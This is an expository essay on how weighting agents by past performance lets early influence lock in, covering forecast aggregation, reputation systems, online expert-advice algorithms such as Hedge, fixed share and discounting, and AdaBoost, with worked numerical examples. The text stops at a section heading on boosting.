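# Preventing early influence from locking in where agents are weighted by track record

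## How track record becomes influence, and how early influence locks in

Many systems that combine the judgement or work of several agents (people, companies or computer programs) give more influence to those that have done well before. Forecasting platforms give more weight to users whose earlier predictions were accurate, online marketplaces show well-rated sellers more prominently, and some organisations that run on a blockchain (a shared ledger with no central keeper) count votes in proportion to reputation points. Designers of networks of AI agents have proposed similar scores to help programs choose which other programs to work with.

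An agent's track record is the scored history of its past forecasts, decisions or transactions. An agent's weight is its share of influence over the joint result, and the weights add up to one. An incumbent has a long record and a large weight, while a newcomer has little or no record. Lock-in is influence that persists because an agent gained it early, even when a newcomer is equally good or better.

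### A weighted average of forecasts

Suppose three forecasters estimate the chance that a parliament will pass a bill. A gives 80%, B gives 60% and C gives 30%, so the plain average is 57%. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and over past questions A averages 0.10, B 0.20 and C 0.40. One simple rule, which *Anchor Attention for Hybrid Crowd Forecasts Aggregation* (2020) used, sets each weight in proportion to the inverse of the average Brier score. The inverses are 10, 5 and 2.5, so the weights are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, and the combined forecast rises to 67%. This rule alone cannot weight a newcomer, who has no score yet. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026) leaves accuracy out of a forecaster's weight until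 at least one of that person's questions has resolved.

Weighting agents by past accuracy makes sense because accuracy carries over from one period to the next. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared consecutive seasons of a 2011–2015 geopolitical forecasting tournament. A forecaster's accuracy in one season correlated at 0.70 with accuracy in the next, the highest figure for any indicator tested. Keeping only the people with the best earlier records also gave some of the clearest improvements in the combined forecast. Part of the 0.70 may reflect diligence, since the measure multiplied accuracy by the share of questions a person answered. Past accuracy also correlated at only 0.13 with the accuracy of a single forecast, because any one outcome depends mostly on chance.

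*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov et al., 2017) found that a plain average of forecasts did worse than a prediction market in the same tournament. Team forecasts did better than the market once the researchers weighted people by past performance, favoured recent forecasts and recalibrated the result. The comparison does not show how much of the gain came from weighting by past performance.

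Unequal weights do harm when the agents are equally good. In a reputation system where every rater has the same error, any departure from equal weights increases the error of the combined rating (*Perceptions and Truth*, 2013). With independent errors of equal size, the variance of the average is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. That sum is 1/3 for three equal weights and 3/7 for the weights above, which is 29% more. Weights also contain errors of their own because they are estimated from a finite record. Kim, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes*, give this as the reason a plain average so often beats weights estimated to be optimal.

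### Two tests for lock-in

A large weight is no fault in itself. If one forecaster really is much better than the rest, the system should rely heavily on that person. Two tests separate such deserved concentration from lock-in, and each measures a length of time:

- Entry: bring in a newcomer exactly as good as the incumbent, and count the periods until their weights are equal.
- Decline: let the incumbent's performance fall, and count the periods during which it keeps the weight it earned before.

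In a system that gives a good agent 10 points per period and sets weight in proportion to points, an incumbent with 100 good periods has 1,000 points. An equally good newcomer never catches up, because both gain 10 points per period. After another 100 periods, the incumbent has 2,000 points and the newcomer has 1,000. Even if the incumbent stops earning points, the newcomer still needs 100 periods to match it.

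If the system cuts every agent's points by 10% each period before adding new ones, the incumbent's total settles at 100, where the loss of 10 equals the gain of 10. The newcomer reaches 90 points in 22 periods. If the incumbent stops earning, the newcomer overtakes it in 7 periods.

A system can give weight to capable newcomers quickly but be slow to reduce the weight of incumbents whose performance declines. If weight depends on lifetime success rate, a newcomer who succeeds 80% of the time soon has about the same weight as an incumbent with the same rate. But an incumbent with 800 successes in 1,000 attempts, whose true rate then drops to 50%, still has a lifetime rate of 77% after another hundred attempts.

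Whether a lag is too long depends on how quickly the agents' skill changes. A lag of 22 periods matters little if skill lasts for hundreds of periods, but it matters a great deal if a different agent becomes the best every ten periods.

### Three sources of lock-in

The lifetime average includes stale evidence, results that once measured an agent well but no longer do. An agent can exploit the delay before its score reflects a change in behavior. *Ranking in evolving complex networks* (2017) describes a scenario in which a user behaves reliably until reaching a high reputation and then starts to commit fraud. A formula that gives recent evaluations more weight lowers that user's score quickly.

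Selective feedback, in which an agent adds to its record only when someone chooses it, is a different problem. A seller builds a record only by selling, whereas a tournament forecaster builds one on every question he or she answers, whatever weight the organisers give the answer. Suppose buyers know an incumbent who satisfies 80% of customers. They try a newcomer who would satisfy 90%, and from then on they buy from whichever seller has the higher rate. One time in ten, the newcomer's first sale goes badly. The newcomer's record is then zero out of one, so buyers return to the incumbent and the newcomer never gets the further sales that would correct the mistake. Early good luck can also reinforce itself, as in urn models, where each ball drawn goes back with another of the same colour.

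Selective feedback may also reduce effort. *Incentivizing High Quality Entrants When Creators Are Strategic* (2025) models content platforms where many entrants never get enough early exposure for their work to matter. They expect this, so they try less, and their weaker work gives the platform a reason to keep their exposure low.

Influence also locks in when it brings further advantage. The clearest example is money, because an incumbent with 1,000 coins can outbid a newcomer with 10 for any job priced above 10, even one the newcomer would do better. Influence can also bring the power to judge rivals. *Reputation*, by De Filippi, Shimony and Tenorio-Fornés, describes blockchain organisations whose members vote on whether to give one member 50 reputation points or take 100 from another. Each vote counts in proportion to the voter's own reputation.

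*Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) proposes a voting protocol for AI agents that maintain a shared knowledge base. An agent's score rises when its vote matches the final decision. The agents whose votes carry the most weight have the most influence on that decision, so the score partly measures agreement with them.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, uses the term "reputation capture" for a loop in which agents with a good reputation attract more interactions and so gain more reputation, whatever their quality. It also warns of a second loop, in which capable agents earn money, buy computing power and become more capable. The evidence for this second loop is an experiment in which more capable agents negotiated better deals, which supports only one step of it. The report adds that nobody has yet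 observed agents capturing their own infrastructure at scale.

### Decay, inflation, resets and floors

Decay makes old results count for less as time passes, usually by a constant factor per period. It shrinks the lead of an agent that has stopped earning points if weight depends on a sum of points, but may leave the lead unchanged if weight depends on an average. In Johnson's protocol, good and bad evidence both shrink by about 1% per round, so an idle agent's average score stays the same while the amount of evidence behind it falls by half in 69 rounds. Johnson adds decay to prevent "permanent authority", but the voting weight depends partly on the average, so an idle incumbent keeps that part of its weight. Decay does make new results move the average faster once the agent returns.

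Inflation means issuing new points or money, which shrinks old holdings as a share of the total. A reset erases records, fully or partly, at set times or when an agent replaces its identity. Some agents reset their own records by whitewashing, which means dropping a damaged identity and starting again under a new one. Prost (2026), in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, argues that a fresh identity must therefore be worth less than a damaged one. Where identities are easy to obtain, this limits how generous a system can be to newcomers.

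A floor is a minimum weight, or a minimum chance of being tried, that every agent keeps. *Internet 3.0* (2025) proposes ranking AI agents with a fixed starting share mixed into every score, so that even an agent with no history keeps some visibility. If agents build records only through sales or jobs, a minimum weight does little against selective feedback. Guaranteeing every agent some chance of being tried produces the missing evidence, but wastes some trials on poor agents.

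The app store in *Auctions Meet Bandits* (2025) gets a similar effect by assigning new advertisers a high initial quality score, so that they win some auctions, and then correcting the score as evidence arrives. Of the advertisers that entered in the first week of the data, 80% received at least 100 impressions within six months.

### When inflation is a tax, and when it is decay

Let N agents hold W points in total, and give each of them c new points. An agent with share s held sW points and now holds sW + c, out of a new total of W + Nc. Write a = Nc/(W + Nc) for the fraction of the new total that consists of new points. Then

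new share = (1 − a)s + a/N.

Giving every agent the same number of new points produces exactly the same shares as taxing every holding at rate a and redistributing the proceeds equally, where a is the new points divided by the new total. With 10 agents, 1,000 existing points and 10 new points each, a is 100/1,100, or 9.1%. An incumbent with 60% of the points falls to 610/1,100, or 55.5%, a newcomer with none rises to 0.9%, and an agent with one tenth stays there. Each round multiplies every agent's distance from the equal share by 1 − a.

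The tax rate a falls if c stays fixed while W grows. In this example a is 1/11 in the first round, 1/20 in the tenth and 1/110 in the hundredth, and it tends to zero. If the system also gives rewards in proportion to existing holdings, so that W grows by a constant percentage each round, the tax rates over all rounds add up to a finite amount, so part of an early lead is permanent. To keep the rate constant, a designer has to raise c in proportion to W or stop W from growing.

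Circles, a digital currency, takes the second approach. According to Circles' page on its *personal currency*, every user receives one token an hour regardless of when they joined, and all balances shrink by 7% a year. A forum post, *Issuance of Circles over time*, calculates that an untouched balance stops growing at about 125,142 tokens, where the yearly loss equals the 8,760 tokens issued each year. The equal issuance never becomes insignificant, but a new user who spends nothing needs about 32 years to reach 90% of that level.

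Equal issue pays agents for being present, whatever they have done. Under the other common kind of inflation, agents receive new points for new results, and the number of points per result grows at a rate g each period. This kind is decay under another name. Let r₀, r₁, … be an agent's results in successive periods, on a constant scale. With growing rewards, its holding after period t is

r₀ + (1 + g)r₁ + … + (1 + g)ᵗrₜ.

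Inflation, which raises the points awarded for a given result by a fraction g each period, gives agents the same shares as decay, which keeps awards fixed and divides existing points by 1 + g each period. Dividing every agent's inflated holding in period t by (1 + g)ᵗ leaves shares unchanged, because the divisor is the same for all. The latest result then counts in full, the one before it counts 1/(1 + g) as much, and so on, just as under decay. For example, suppose g is 25%, an incumbent earned 100 points last period, and a newcomer achieves the same result now. Under inflation, the newcomer gets 125 points and holds 125/225 of the total, or 55.6%. Under decay, the newcomer gets 100 points and the incumbent's 100 shrink to 80, so the newcomer holds 100/180, which is also 55.6%.

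According to its developer guide, Circles lets software show the same holdings either as balances that shrink by 7% a year or as fixed balances while the amount of new currency issued grows. In a forum thread, *Is inflation and demurrage equivalent?* (demurrage is decay applied to money), one user accepts that the stability is the same but expects people to spend more readily when they see their balance fall. The equivalence also applies only to each holder's share of the total. If a system grants a right to anyone with 500 points, a long-time holder keeps that right under inflation but may lose it under decay.

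### The trade-off between speed and noise

Weighting agents only by their recent results lets the weights adapt quickly, but makes it easier to mistake luck for skill. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) calculates how often a worse forecaster gets a better Brier score by luck. When the true probability is 50% on every question, a forecaster who is ten percentage points off still beats one who knows the true probability about 16% of the time over 100 questions, and 2% of the time over 400.

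The same arithmetic applies when the weight of older results decays. If each result counts λ times as much as the one after it, the weighted average is about as noisy as a plain average of (1 + λ)/(1 − λ) results. To match a plain average of 100 questions, λ must be about 0.98, and a result then loses half its influence after about 35 more questions. To match 400 questions, the half-life must be about 139 questions. Cutting mistaken rankings from one in six to one in fifty therefore means the system takes four times as long to register a decline.

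Giving a large weight to whoever ranks first makes the problem worse. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) simulated tournaments with 300 contestants of varying accuracy. On 100 questions with even odds, a perfect forecaster answers 50% every time and always finishes with a total Brier score of 25. Some of the many less accurate contestants will get lucky and score better, so the winner may not be one of the best forecasters.

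Too long a memory does harm when conditions change. Kim and colleagues write that adjusting a forecasting model by its latest errors removes much of the bias after a real shift, but only adds variance if there was no shift. Algorithms for combining expert advice often multiply each expert's weight by a factor that falls as its latest loss rises. Researchers who study these algorithms measure the total shortfall as regret, which is how much worse the combined system did than the best agent, or the best sequence of agents, in hindsight. A long memory works well for the comparison with a single best agent, but keeping up with a sequence in which the best agent changes requires a shorter one.

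Prost concludes that the length of memory has to match the pace of the network, since a post on X loses half its activity within minutes while scientific papers stay in use for years. Prost also recommends keeping two numbers for each agent, a score that favours recent results and a measure of confidence that grows with evidence. Prost's chosen formula gives an agent with r good and s bad results an uncertainty of 2/(r + s + 2). At the same 80% success rate, an agent with ten results has an uncertainty of 17%, and one with a hundred has 2%. Decay shrinks r and s, so an idle agent's uncertainty rises again. With both numbers, a system can give an agent little weight because it lacks evidence, without rating it as bad, and can direct trials to the agents with the least evidence.

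## How algorithms that combine expert advice let a late improver catch up

Computer scientists study the weighting of agents by track record as "prediction with expert advice". An expert is anything that issues forecasts, such as a person, a statistical model, or a fixed rule like "tomorrow will be like today". In each round, every expert gives a forecast, and an algorithm combines the forecasts using its current weights. Once the outcome is known, every expert receives a loss between 0 (perfect) and 1. The theory's results require no assumption about how outcomes arise, so they hold even if an opponent picks the outcomes to make the algorithm do badly.

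In this setting, incumbents and newcomers build their records at the same speed, so if an early lead lasts too long, the cause is the weighting rule rather than selective feedback.

### Weighted majority

*The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (Littlestone and Warmuth, 1992) covers yes-or-no forecasts. Every expert starts with a weight of 1. The algorithm adds up the weights behind each answer and follows the answer with the larger total. When it makes a mistake, it multiplies the weight of every expert who was wrong by a fixed factor β (0 ≤ β < 1).

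The proof that this works takes only a few lines. If the algorithm makes a mistake, at least half of the total weight was on the wrong side, so the total falls to at most (1 + β)/2 of what it was. After M mistakes, N experts together hold at most N((1 + β)/2)ᴹ. The best expert, who made m mistakes, still holds at least βᵐ, and one expert cannot hold more than the total. Rearranging gives

M ≤ (ln N + m ln(1/β)) / ln(2/(1 + β)).

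With ten experts and β = 1/2, this bound comes to 8 + 2.4m. If the best expert makes 20 mistakes, the algorithm makes at most 56. The bound grows only logarithmically with the number of experts, so adding many poor experts raises it only slightly.

Whether an expert can recover depends on β. At β = 0, a single mistake removes an expert permanently, and no weight remains once every expert has made one. With any β above 0, each loss of weight is reversible, but the algorithm learns more slowly. Littlestone and Warmuth also describe a randomised version, which follows one expert drawn with probability proportional to weight. Its expected rate of mistakes can come arbitrarily close to the best expert's, while the bound for the yes-or-no vote stays at about twice the best expert's rate.

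### Hedge and its regret bound

Freund and Schapire (1997), in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, extended the method to losses of any size between 0 and 1. Their illustration is a gambler who keeps losing at the races and decides to split a fixed stake among friends according to how well each has been doing. The algorithm, Hedge, multiplies each expert's weight after every round by

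exp(−η × loss),

and then rescales the weights to add up to one. The learning rate η sets how strongly one round's result moves the weights. With η = 0.5, an expert who loses 0.2 more than another in a round sees the ratio between their weights fall by about 10%.

Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so an expert's weight depends only on its total loss so far, and a loss in the first round counts as much as one in the latest round.

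Freund and Schapire proved that Hedge's average loss per round approaches that of the best single expert, and that with a well-chosen η the gap shrinks at least as fast as √(ln N / T) over T rounds. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012), in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)*, analyse a more general algorithm. When it reduces to plain Hedge, their result becomes

regret ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

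The first term comes from starting without knowing which expert is best, and the second comes from reacting to every round's losses. Raising η shrinks the first term while increasing the second. The bound is smallest at η = √(8 ln N / T), where it equals √(T ln N / 2). For two experts, that is 8.3 over 200 rounds and 83 over 20,000, so the bound per round drops from 0.04 to 0.004.

### A guarantee that permits lock-in

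This bound compares Hedge with the single expert whose total loss over the period is lowest. An algorithm can nearly match that loss while following the wrong expert half the time.

Suppose expert A loses 0.4 and expert B loses 0.6 in each of the first 100 rounds, and then their losses swap. After those 100 rounds, A's total loss is 20 lower than B's. With η = 0.5, the ratio of their weights is e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1, so B holds about 0.005% of the weight. The gap in total loss then shrinks by 0.2 per round, so B needs another 100 rounds to catch up. If the swap had come after 1,000 rounds, B would need another 1,000. Changing η changes how unequal the weights become, but not when they become equal again.

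After 200 rounds, A and B have each lost 100 in total, and Hedge has lost 100.1. Its regret against the best single expert is therefore 0.1, far below the bound. But following A for the first half and B for the second would have lost only 80. Hedge lost about 20 more than that, nearly all of it in the second half, while it kept following A.

Longer phases do not reduce the shortfall per round. If each phase lasts 1,000 rounds, the total shortfall against the best sequence grows to 200, which is still 0.1 per round. *Dynamic Regret via Discounted-to-Dynamic Reduction* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar known result for the wider family of methods that choose by the whole past record. The regret of these methods against a changing target can grow in proportion to time even if conditions change only mildly.

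### Fixed share

Littlestone and Warmuth had already tried a remedy, a variant of weighted majority that stops cutting an expert's weight once it falls to a set fraction of the average weight. They showed that however the rounds are divided into segments, each with its own best expert, the limit on the algorithm's mistakes in a segment depends only on the number of experts and the mistakes of that segment's best expert. With ten experts, β = 1/2 and a floor at a tenth of the average weight, the algorithm makes at most 24 mistakes per segment, plus 3.1 for every mistake by the segment's best expert. Without the floor, the limit is 8 mistakes plus 2.4 for every mistake by the best expert, but it applies only to a single best expert over the whole period.

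Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, introduced the version that later work has mostly built on, called fixed share. It first performs the Hedge update, which gives each expert an interim weight v. It then takes a fraction a of all the weight and divides it equally:

new weight = (1 − a)v + a/N.

This is the same formula as the tax with equal redistribution in the previous section. No expert's weight can fall below a/N. In Herbster and Warmuth's original form, each expert gives a fraction of its weight only to the other experts, so with two experts, giving away 0.5% is equivalent to setting a = 1%.

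In the example, a = 0.01 keeps B's weight at 0.5% or more, however long A has led. At 0.5%, the odds against B are 199 to 1. B's better results shrink those odds by a factor of e^0.1 each round, so B's weight equals A's within 53 rounds.

B actually needs fewer rounds, because its weight never falls to the floor. Before B improves, it loses about a tenth of its weight to A each round and regains some through sharing, and the two effects balance when B holds 5%. Once B improves, it climbs from 5% to draw level with A in 24 rounds, with sharing now working in its favour. Over the 200 rounds, fixed share loses about 88, compared with 100.1 for plain Hedge and 80 for the best sequence.

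The bound that Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues give for fixed share compares it with any sequence of experts that switches m times:

regret ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8 + (m/η) ln(N/a) + ((T − 1 − m)/η) ln(1/(1 − a)).

The first two terms come from Hedge's bound. The third adds a fixed amount for each switch, and the fourth accounts for the loss from sharing weight in all the other rounds. With one switch in 200 rounds, the four terms are 1.4, 12.5, 10.6 and 4.0, a total of 28.5. The actual shortfall of 8 is much smaller because the bound must also cover the worst possible sequence of losses.

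The penalty for a switch grows with the logarithm of N, the number of experts, because the algorithm divides the shared weight among all of them. Having many other experts therefore slows a late improver only moderately. Starting from the minimum weight, B needs at most about 53 rounds to catch up in a pool of 2, 92 in a pool of 100 and 138 in a pool of 10,000.

An algorithm can also impose a floor without sharing. It leaves the weights alone until one falls below a/N, then moves them all to the nearest set of weights in which each is at least a/N. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved almost the same bound for both methods, though the bound for sharing is slightly better.

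Fixed share can also admit experts who were absent at the start. In *Adapting to Non-stationarity with Growing Expert Ensembles* (Shalizi, Klinkner and colleagues, 2011), a new statistical model trained only on recent data joins the pool at regular intervals. It starts with *a*/N of the weight, the same share that fixed share guarantees every expert. To forecast US economic growth from 252 quarterly figures, the researchers added a model every four years and allowed for 15 changes of best model. Those choices imply that *a* is about 6%, so the sixteenth model entered with 0.4% of the weight. The researchers proved a regret bound of the usual form for the growing pool, but left open how much weight an expert without a record should get.

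### Variable share

Fixed share takes the same fraction of weight from every expert, however well it is doing. Herbster and Warmuth's second algorithm, variable share, makes that fraction depend on the expert's latest loss. Dzhamtyrova and Maple (2021) describe both rules in *Anomaly Detection with Superexperts under Delayed Feedback*. Under variable share, an expert keeps a fraction (1 − α)^loss of its weight, and the others divide the rest equally. It therefore gives up nothing when its loss is 0 and a fraction α of its weight when its loss is 1, the maximum.

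If the better expert in the example instead loses 0 each round and the worse one loses 0.2, with α at 1%, A shares no weight during the first phase. B's weight shrinks towards zero, as it would under plain Hedge. In the first round of the second phase, A loses 0.2 and passes 0.2% of its weight to B. B's weight grows from there and matches A's after about 40 rounds, whether the first phase lasted 1,000 rounds or a million. Keeping B in reserve adds almost nothing to the system's total loss.

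The bounds reflect this difference. With k switches, Herbster and Warmuth's bound for fixed share contains a term that grows with k ln(T/k). The bound for variable share replaces T with the total loss of the best sequence, so rounds in which the right expert makes no error add nothing. Variable share's advantage shrinks if even the best expert regularly loses 0.4, as in the original example, because A then gives up weight throughout its lead. Variable share also needs losses with an upper limit, so Dzhamtyrova and Maple used it with squared errors and used fixed share for the logarithmic loss, which has no limit.

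### Discounting old losses

Decay changes the record itself by multiplying every expert's past total loss by a discount factor λ, for example 0.98, before adding each round's losses. As with the decaying points in the previous section, A's lead levels off, here at 0.2/(1 − 0.98) = 10. After a long first phase, B takes about 34 rounds to draw level. By then half of A's old lead has faded, and B's new results cancel the other half. After a first phase of 100 rounds, B takes about 31.

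With discounting, if B improves by as much as A worsens, B draws level after one half-life of the record, regardless of whether the gap is 0.2 or 0.02. Under fixed share, the time depends on both the gap and the learning rate η. When η is 0.1 instead of 0.5, the limit for catching up from the floor rises from 53 rounds to 265.

### The price when nothing changes

Suppose A stays better forever. Plain Hedge loses about 1.4 more than A in total, however long the run, because B's weight shrinks toward zero. Fixed share with a = 0.01 leaves B with 5% of the weight, which adds 0.01 to the loss each round, so after 1,000 rounds it has lost about 11 more than A. The table gives approximate figures for several settings, all with η = 0.5 and a gap of 0.2.

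| Rule | B's weight after a long lead by A | Extra loss per round while A leads | Rounds for B to draw level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Hedge | near 0 | near 0 | as many as A led |
| Fixed share, a = 0.001 | 0.5% | 0.001 | 46 |
| Fixed share, a = 0.01 | 5% | 0.01 | 24 |
| Fixed share, a = 0.1 | 31% | 0.06 | 6 |
| Discount factor 0.98 | 0.7% | 0.001 | 34 |

Raising a from 0.001 to 0.01 multiplies the ongoing extra loss by ten but only halves the catch-up time. In this example, the larger value is better if the best expert changes more often than about once every 500 rounds.

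Both remedies do worse when the gap between the experts is small. If A is better by only 0.02 per round, plain Hedge would eventually move nearly all the weight to A. But B keeps 38% of the weight under the discount and 29% under fixed share with a = 0.01, no matter how much evidence accumulates.

Plain Hedge has the opposite fault when the experts are equally good. Suppose two experts' losses differ by 0.5 each round, in a random direction. After 10,000 rounds a typical gap in total loss is 50, and with η = 0.5 the lucky expert holds nearly all the weight. Hedge's loss is defined as the weighted average of the experts' losses, so this concentration does not raise its expected loss. But it loses the benefit of averaging independent errors, and an unlucky expert that later improves must first make up a deficit that was due to chance. Setting η to 0.024, the value the formula above gives for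 10,000 rounds, would hold the ratio of their weights to about 3 to 1.

### Guarantees on every interval

Fixed share's bound depends on the number of switches. Another way to rule out lock-in is to require the algorithm to do well on every stretch of consecutive rounds, compared with the best expert on that stretch. The largest shortfall on any stretch is called the adaptive regret. Plain Hedge fails this test badly because, after a first phase of 1,000 rounds, it trails B by nearly the full 20 over the next 100 rounds.

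Zhang, Liu and Zhou (2019) trace the idea of adaptive regret to an intermediate step in Littlestone and Warmuth's proof for shifting experts, and its formal definition to a 2007 paper by Hazan and Seshadhri, in *Adaptive Regret of Convex and Smooth Functions*. Fixed share also meets this standard. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues showed that if the designer tunes a and η for stretches of up to τ rounds, the regret on any of them is at most √((τ/2) ln(eNτ)), where e is about 2.718. With two experts, this limit is 66 over 1,000 rounds, well below the regret of 200 from following the wrong expert. Over 100 rounds it is 18, barely below the corresponding 20, so the guarantee is of little use on short stretches.

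An algorithm tuned for one length also performs poorly on stretches of other lengths. In 2015 Daniely and colleagues proposed a stricter standard, strongly adaptive regret, under which the permitted shortfall on each stretch depends on its length. Zhang and colleagues explain that algorithms meeting this standard run many copies of a basic learner, each confined to its own block of rounds. The blocks have lengths 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and blocks of the same length follow one another without gaps. An outer algorithm weights the copies that are active in each round.

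This amounts to running scheduled resets alongside copies that keep longer records. If B overtakes A at round 1,001, the copies that start at round 1,024 use only rounds in which B is better, so A's thousand-round lead does not affect them. If A stays ahead, the outer algorithm can keep relying on the copies with longer records. The number of active copies grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so a run of a million rounds needs only about 20.

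### When nobody knows how fast skill changes

If a designer knew that the best expert would change m times in T rounds, a sensible sharing rate would be a = m/(T − 1), which Shalizi and colleagues use in their bound. For one change in 200 rounds, this is about 0.5%. In *Combining Expert Advice Efficiently*, Koolen and de Rooij (2008) derive fixed share from probability theory, with the sharing rate as the assumed chance of a switch in each round. They note that the best expert can change because the world changes or because the experts do, for instance when some learn faster than others. They warn against reading the assumption as a belief about a "true" sequence of experts, since experts only predict the data rather than produce them.

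The designer rarely knows m. The universal share algorithm learns the rate from the data by weighing different rates against one another. Bousquet shows in *A Note on Parameter Tuning for On-line Shifting Algorithms* that, under logarithmic loss, the extra loss from learning the rate equals that of estimating the bias of a coin. This extra loss grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, but the memory the algorithm needs grows linearly.

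Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues instead let a and η fall over time on a schedule, so nobody has to fix the length of the run in advance. The floor drops slowly as a falls. If a is 1/t in round t and η stays at 0.5, B needs at most 76 rounds to catch up after a lead of 1,000 rounds, and 122 after a lead of 100,000. These times are still far shorter than under plain Hedge, but they grow if η also falls. A system meant to run indefinitely and stay open to late improvers therefore needs a lower limit on both a and η.

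Discounting raises the same difficulty, since somebody has to choose the discount factor λ. Researchers judge a discounting algorithm by its discounted regret, in which a shortfall from k rounds ago counts λᵏ as much as one from the latest round. The usual proofs fail if we try to avoid choosing λ by running several copies with different discount factors and letting Hedge or fixed share choose among them. *Discounted Online Convex Optimization* (Yang, Yang and Zhang, 2025) attributes this to a mismatch between the guarantee for each copy, which uses that copy's own discount factor, and Hedge and fixed share, which compare all experts on one common measure.

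Their solution uses copies with memory lengths that double from one to the next, up to the length of the whole run, and merges them one after another using a rule that itself discounts. The result holds for a range of discount factors at once. If λ were known, the discounted regret would be of order √(1/(1 − λ)), and not knowing it adds only a factor of √(ln T). Their setting includes choosing weights for a set of experts as a special case.

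A year later, the same three researchers found that no special combining rule was necessary. *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning Achieves Uniform Discounted Regret* (Yang, Yang and Zhang, 2026) shows that discounted regret against a fixed choice is exactly a weighted average of the regrets over the last round, the last two rounds, the last three, and so on. With a discount factor of λ = 0.98 and a long history, the last round alone gets a weight of 2%, the last two get 1.96%, and the average length is 50 rounds. An algorithm with a guarantee on every interval therefore also has a guarantee for every discount factor, so nobody has to choose λ. Existing algorithms that use blocks of doubling length reach the same rate as the 2025 method, and do so for every λ between 0 and 1.

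Wang, Goude and Yao (2026), in *Hedging Memory Horizons for Non-Stationary Prediction via Online Aggregation*, tested a set of memory lengths on French electricity demand. They trained seven forecasting models on data from 2012 to 2018 and then left them unchanged. They then added 16 correction rules, each of which learns from past errors how to combine and shift the seven forecasts. Fifteen of the rules have memories from 20 to 5,000 days, and one has unlimited memory. An outer rule weights the seven models and 16 correction rules by how much each would have improved the combined forecast so far.

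The test ran from January 2019 to January 2021, a period that included the first COVID-19 lockdown. The method received no information about the lockdown. Its typical error (root mean square) was 34.7% lower than when the same outer rule had only the seven original models. Part of that gain comes from correcting errors the models share, rather than from memory length. If all seven models overestimate demand in a lockdown, any weighted average of them will also be too high, but a correction rule can lower the whole forecast.

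Wang and colleagues also show that the best memory length, which balances the noise of a short memory against the delay of a long one, is proportional to √(T/P), where P is the total amount of change over T rounds. If conditions change four times as much over the same number of rounds, the best memory is half as long. However, their guarantee compares the method with the best single memory length over the whole period, and the outer rule adds up results without decay. Lock-in could therefore still occur among the memory lengths, with one that did well for years keeping its weight after a shorter one has become better.

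### Every expert gets a score in every round

All these results require the algorithm to receive every expert's loss after each round, including the losses of experts with almost no weight. Freund and Schapire build this condition into Hedge. B can recover from a weight of 0.5% because its forecasts are still scored in full. Even the randomised version of weighted majority, which follows one expert at a time, scores all of them afterwards.

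The scores may arrive late. Dzhamtyrova and Maple combined 15 programs that look for anomalies in data streams, such as signs of a system failure. Analysts might label the true anomalies only once a week or once a month. The algorithms therefore average each expert's losses over the whole batch and update the weights once per batch. The catch-up times above are then measured in batches, so 24 rounds take two years if labels arrive monthly.

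A floor on weight gives much weaker protection under selective feedback, where the system sees only the results of the experts it picks. Suppose it picks one expert per round, with probability equal to weight. An expert at the floor of 0.5% would be picked once every 200 rounds on average, so collecting 24 scored results would take about 4,800 rounds. The algorithms here suit forecasters who answer every question, or programs that need little computing power to run in the background.

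## Boosting, where each learner's vote is set when it arrives

Boosting is a machine-learning method that builds one accurate classifier out of many weak ones. *The Boosting Approach to Machine Learning* (Schapire, 2002) gives the example of a spam filter. A rule like "an email containing 'buy now' is spam" misses most spam but does better than guessing, and finding many such rules is much easier than finding one accurate rule. Boosting adds the rules one at a time and combines them by a weighted vote. The rules, which researchers call weak learners, are the agents here, and a learner's weight is its vote divided by the sum of all votes.

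AdaBoost, the classic boosting algorithm, tests each learner once, when it arrives, and the result permanently sets the weight of its vote, whereas the experts in the previous section were scored every round.

### How AdaBoost sets a vote

Freund and Schapire derived AdaBoost from Hedge by swapping the roles. The weights now belong to the training examples, such as emails that someone has already marked as spam or not, and each new learner counts as a round. All examples start with equal weight. In each round, AdaBoost

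1. trains a new learner on the weighted examples,
2. adds up the weights of the examples that the learner gets wrong, which gives its weighted error e,
3. gives the learner a vote of ½ ln((1 − e)/e), and
4. multiplies the weight of each example the learner got wrong by (1 − e)/e, then rescales all the weights to add up to one.

A learner with e = 0.30 gets a vote of 0.42, and one with e = 0.45 gets 0.10. At e = 0.50, a learner is no better than guessing and gets a vote of 0. After step 4, the examples that the latest learner got wrong hold half of the total weight, so a copy of that learner added next would get no vote.

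Many very weak learners can combine into a vote that gets few training examples wrong. Schapire shows that the share it gets wrong is at most the product of 2√(e(1 − e)) over all rounds, where e is the weighted error of each round's learner. If e is 0.45 in every round, each factor is about 0.995, and the limit is below 1% after a thousand rounds.

### Credit for adding something new

For instance, three learners might each be wrong on three of ten training examples. Learner A is wrong on examples 1 to 3, so its vote is 0.42. Those three examples then weigh 1/6 each and the other seven 1/14 each. Learner B is wrong on examples 4 to 6, which are lighter than the ones A got wrong were, so its weighted error is 0.21 and its vote is 0.65. Learner C is wrong on examples 7 to 9, which now weigh 1/22 each, so its vote is 0.92. The combined vote is right on all ten examples because at most one learner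 is wrong on each, and any two learners outvote the third.

A rule that weights agents by accuracy alone would give A, B and C the same weight. It would also give full weight to a copy of A, which adds nothing to the result. AdaBoost rewards the later learners here because they are right where the earlier ones are wrong.

This looks like extreme lock-in by the entry test from the first section, since a newcomer that duplicates the latest incumbent gets no weight. This doesn't harm accuracy on a fixed set of data. It would matter to the agents if votes brought them money or further work, because the order of arrival would decide which of two near-identical agents got the credit.

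### Why later votes tend to be small

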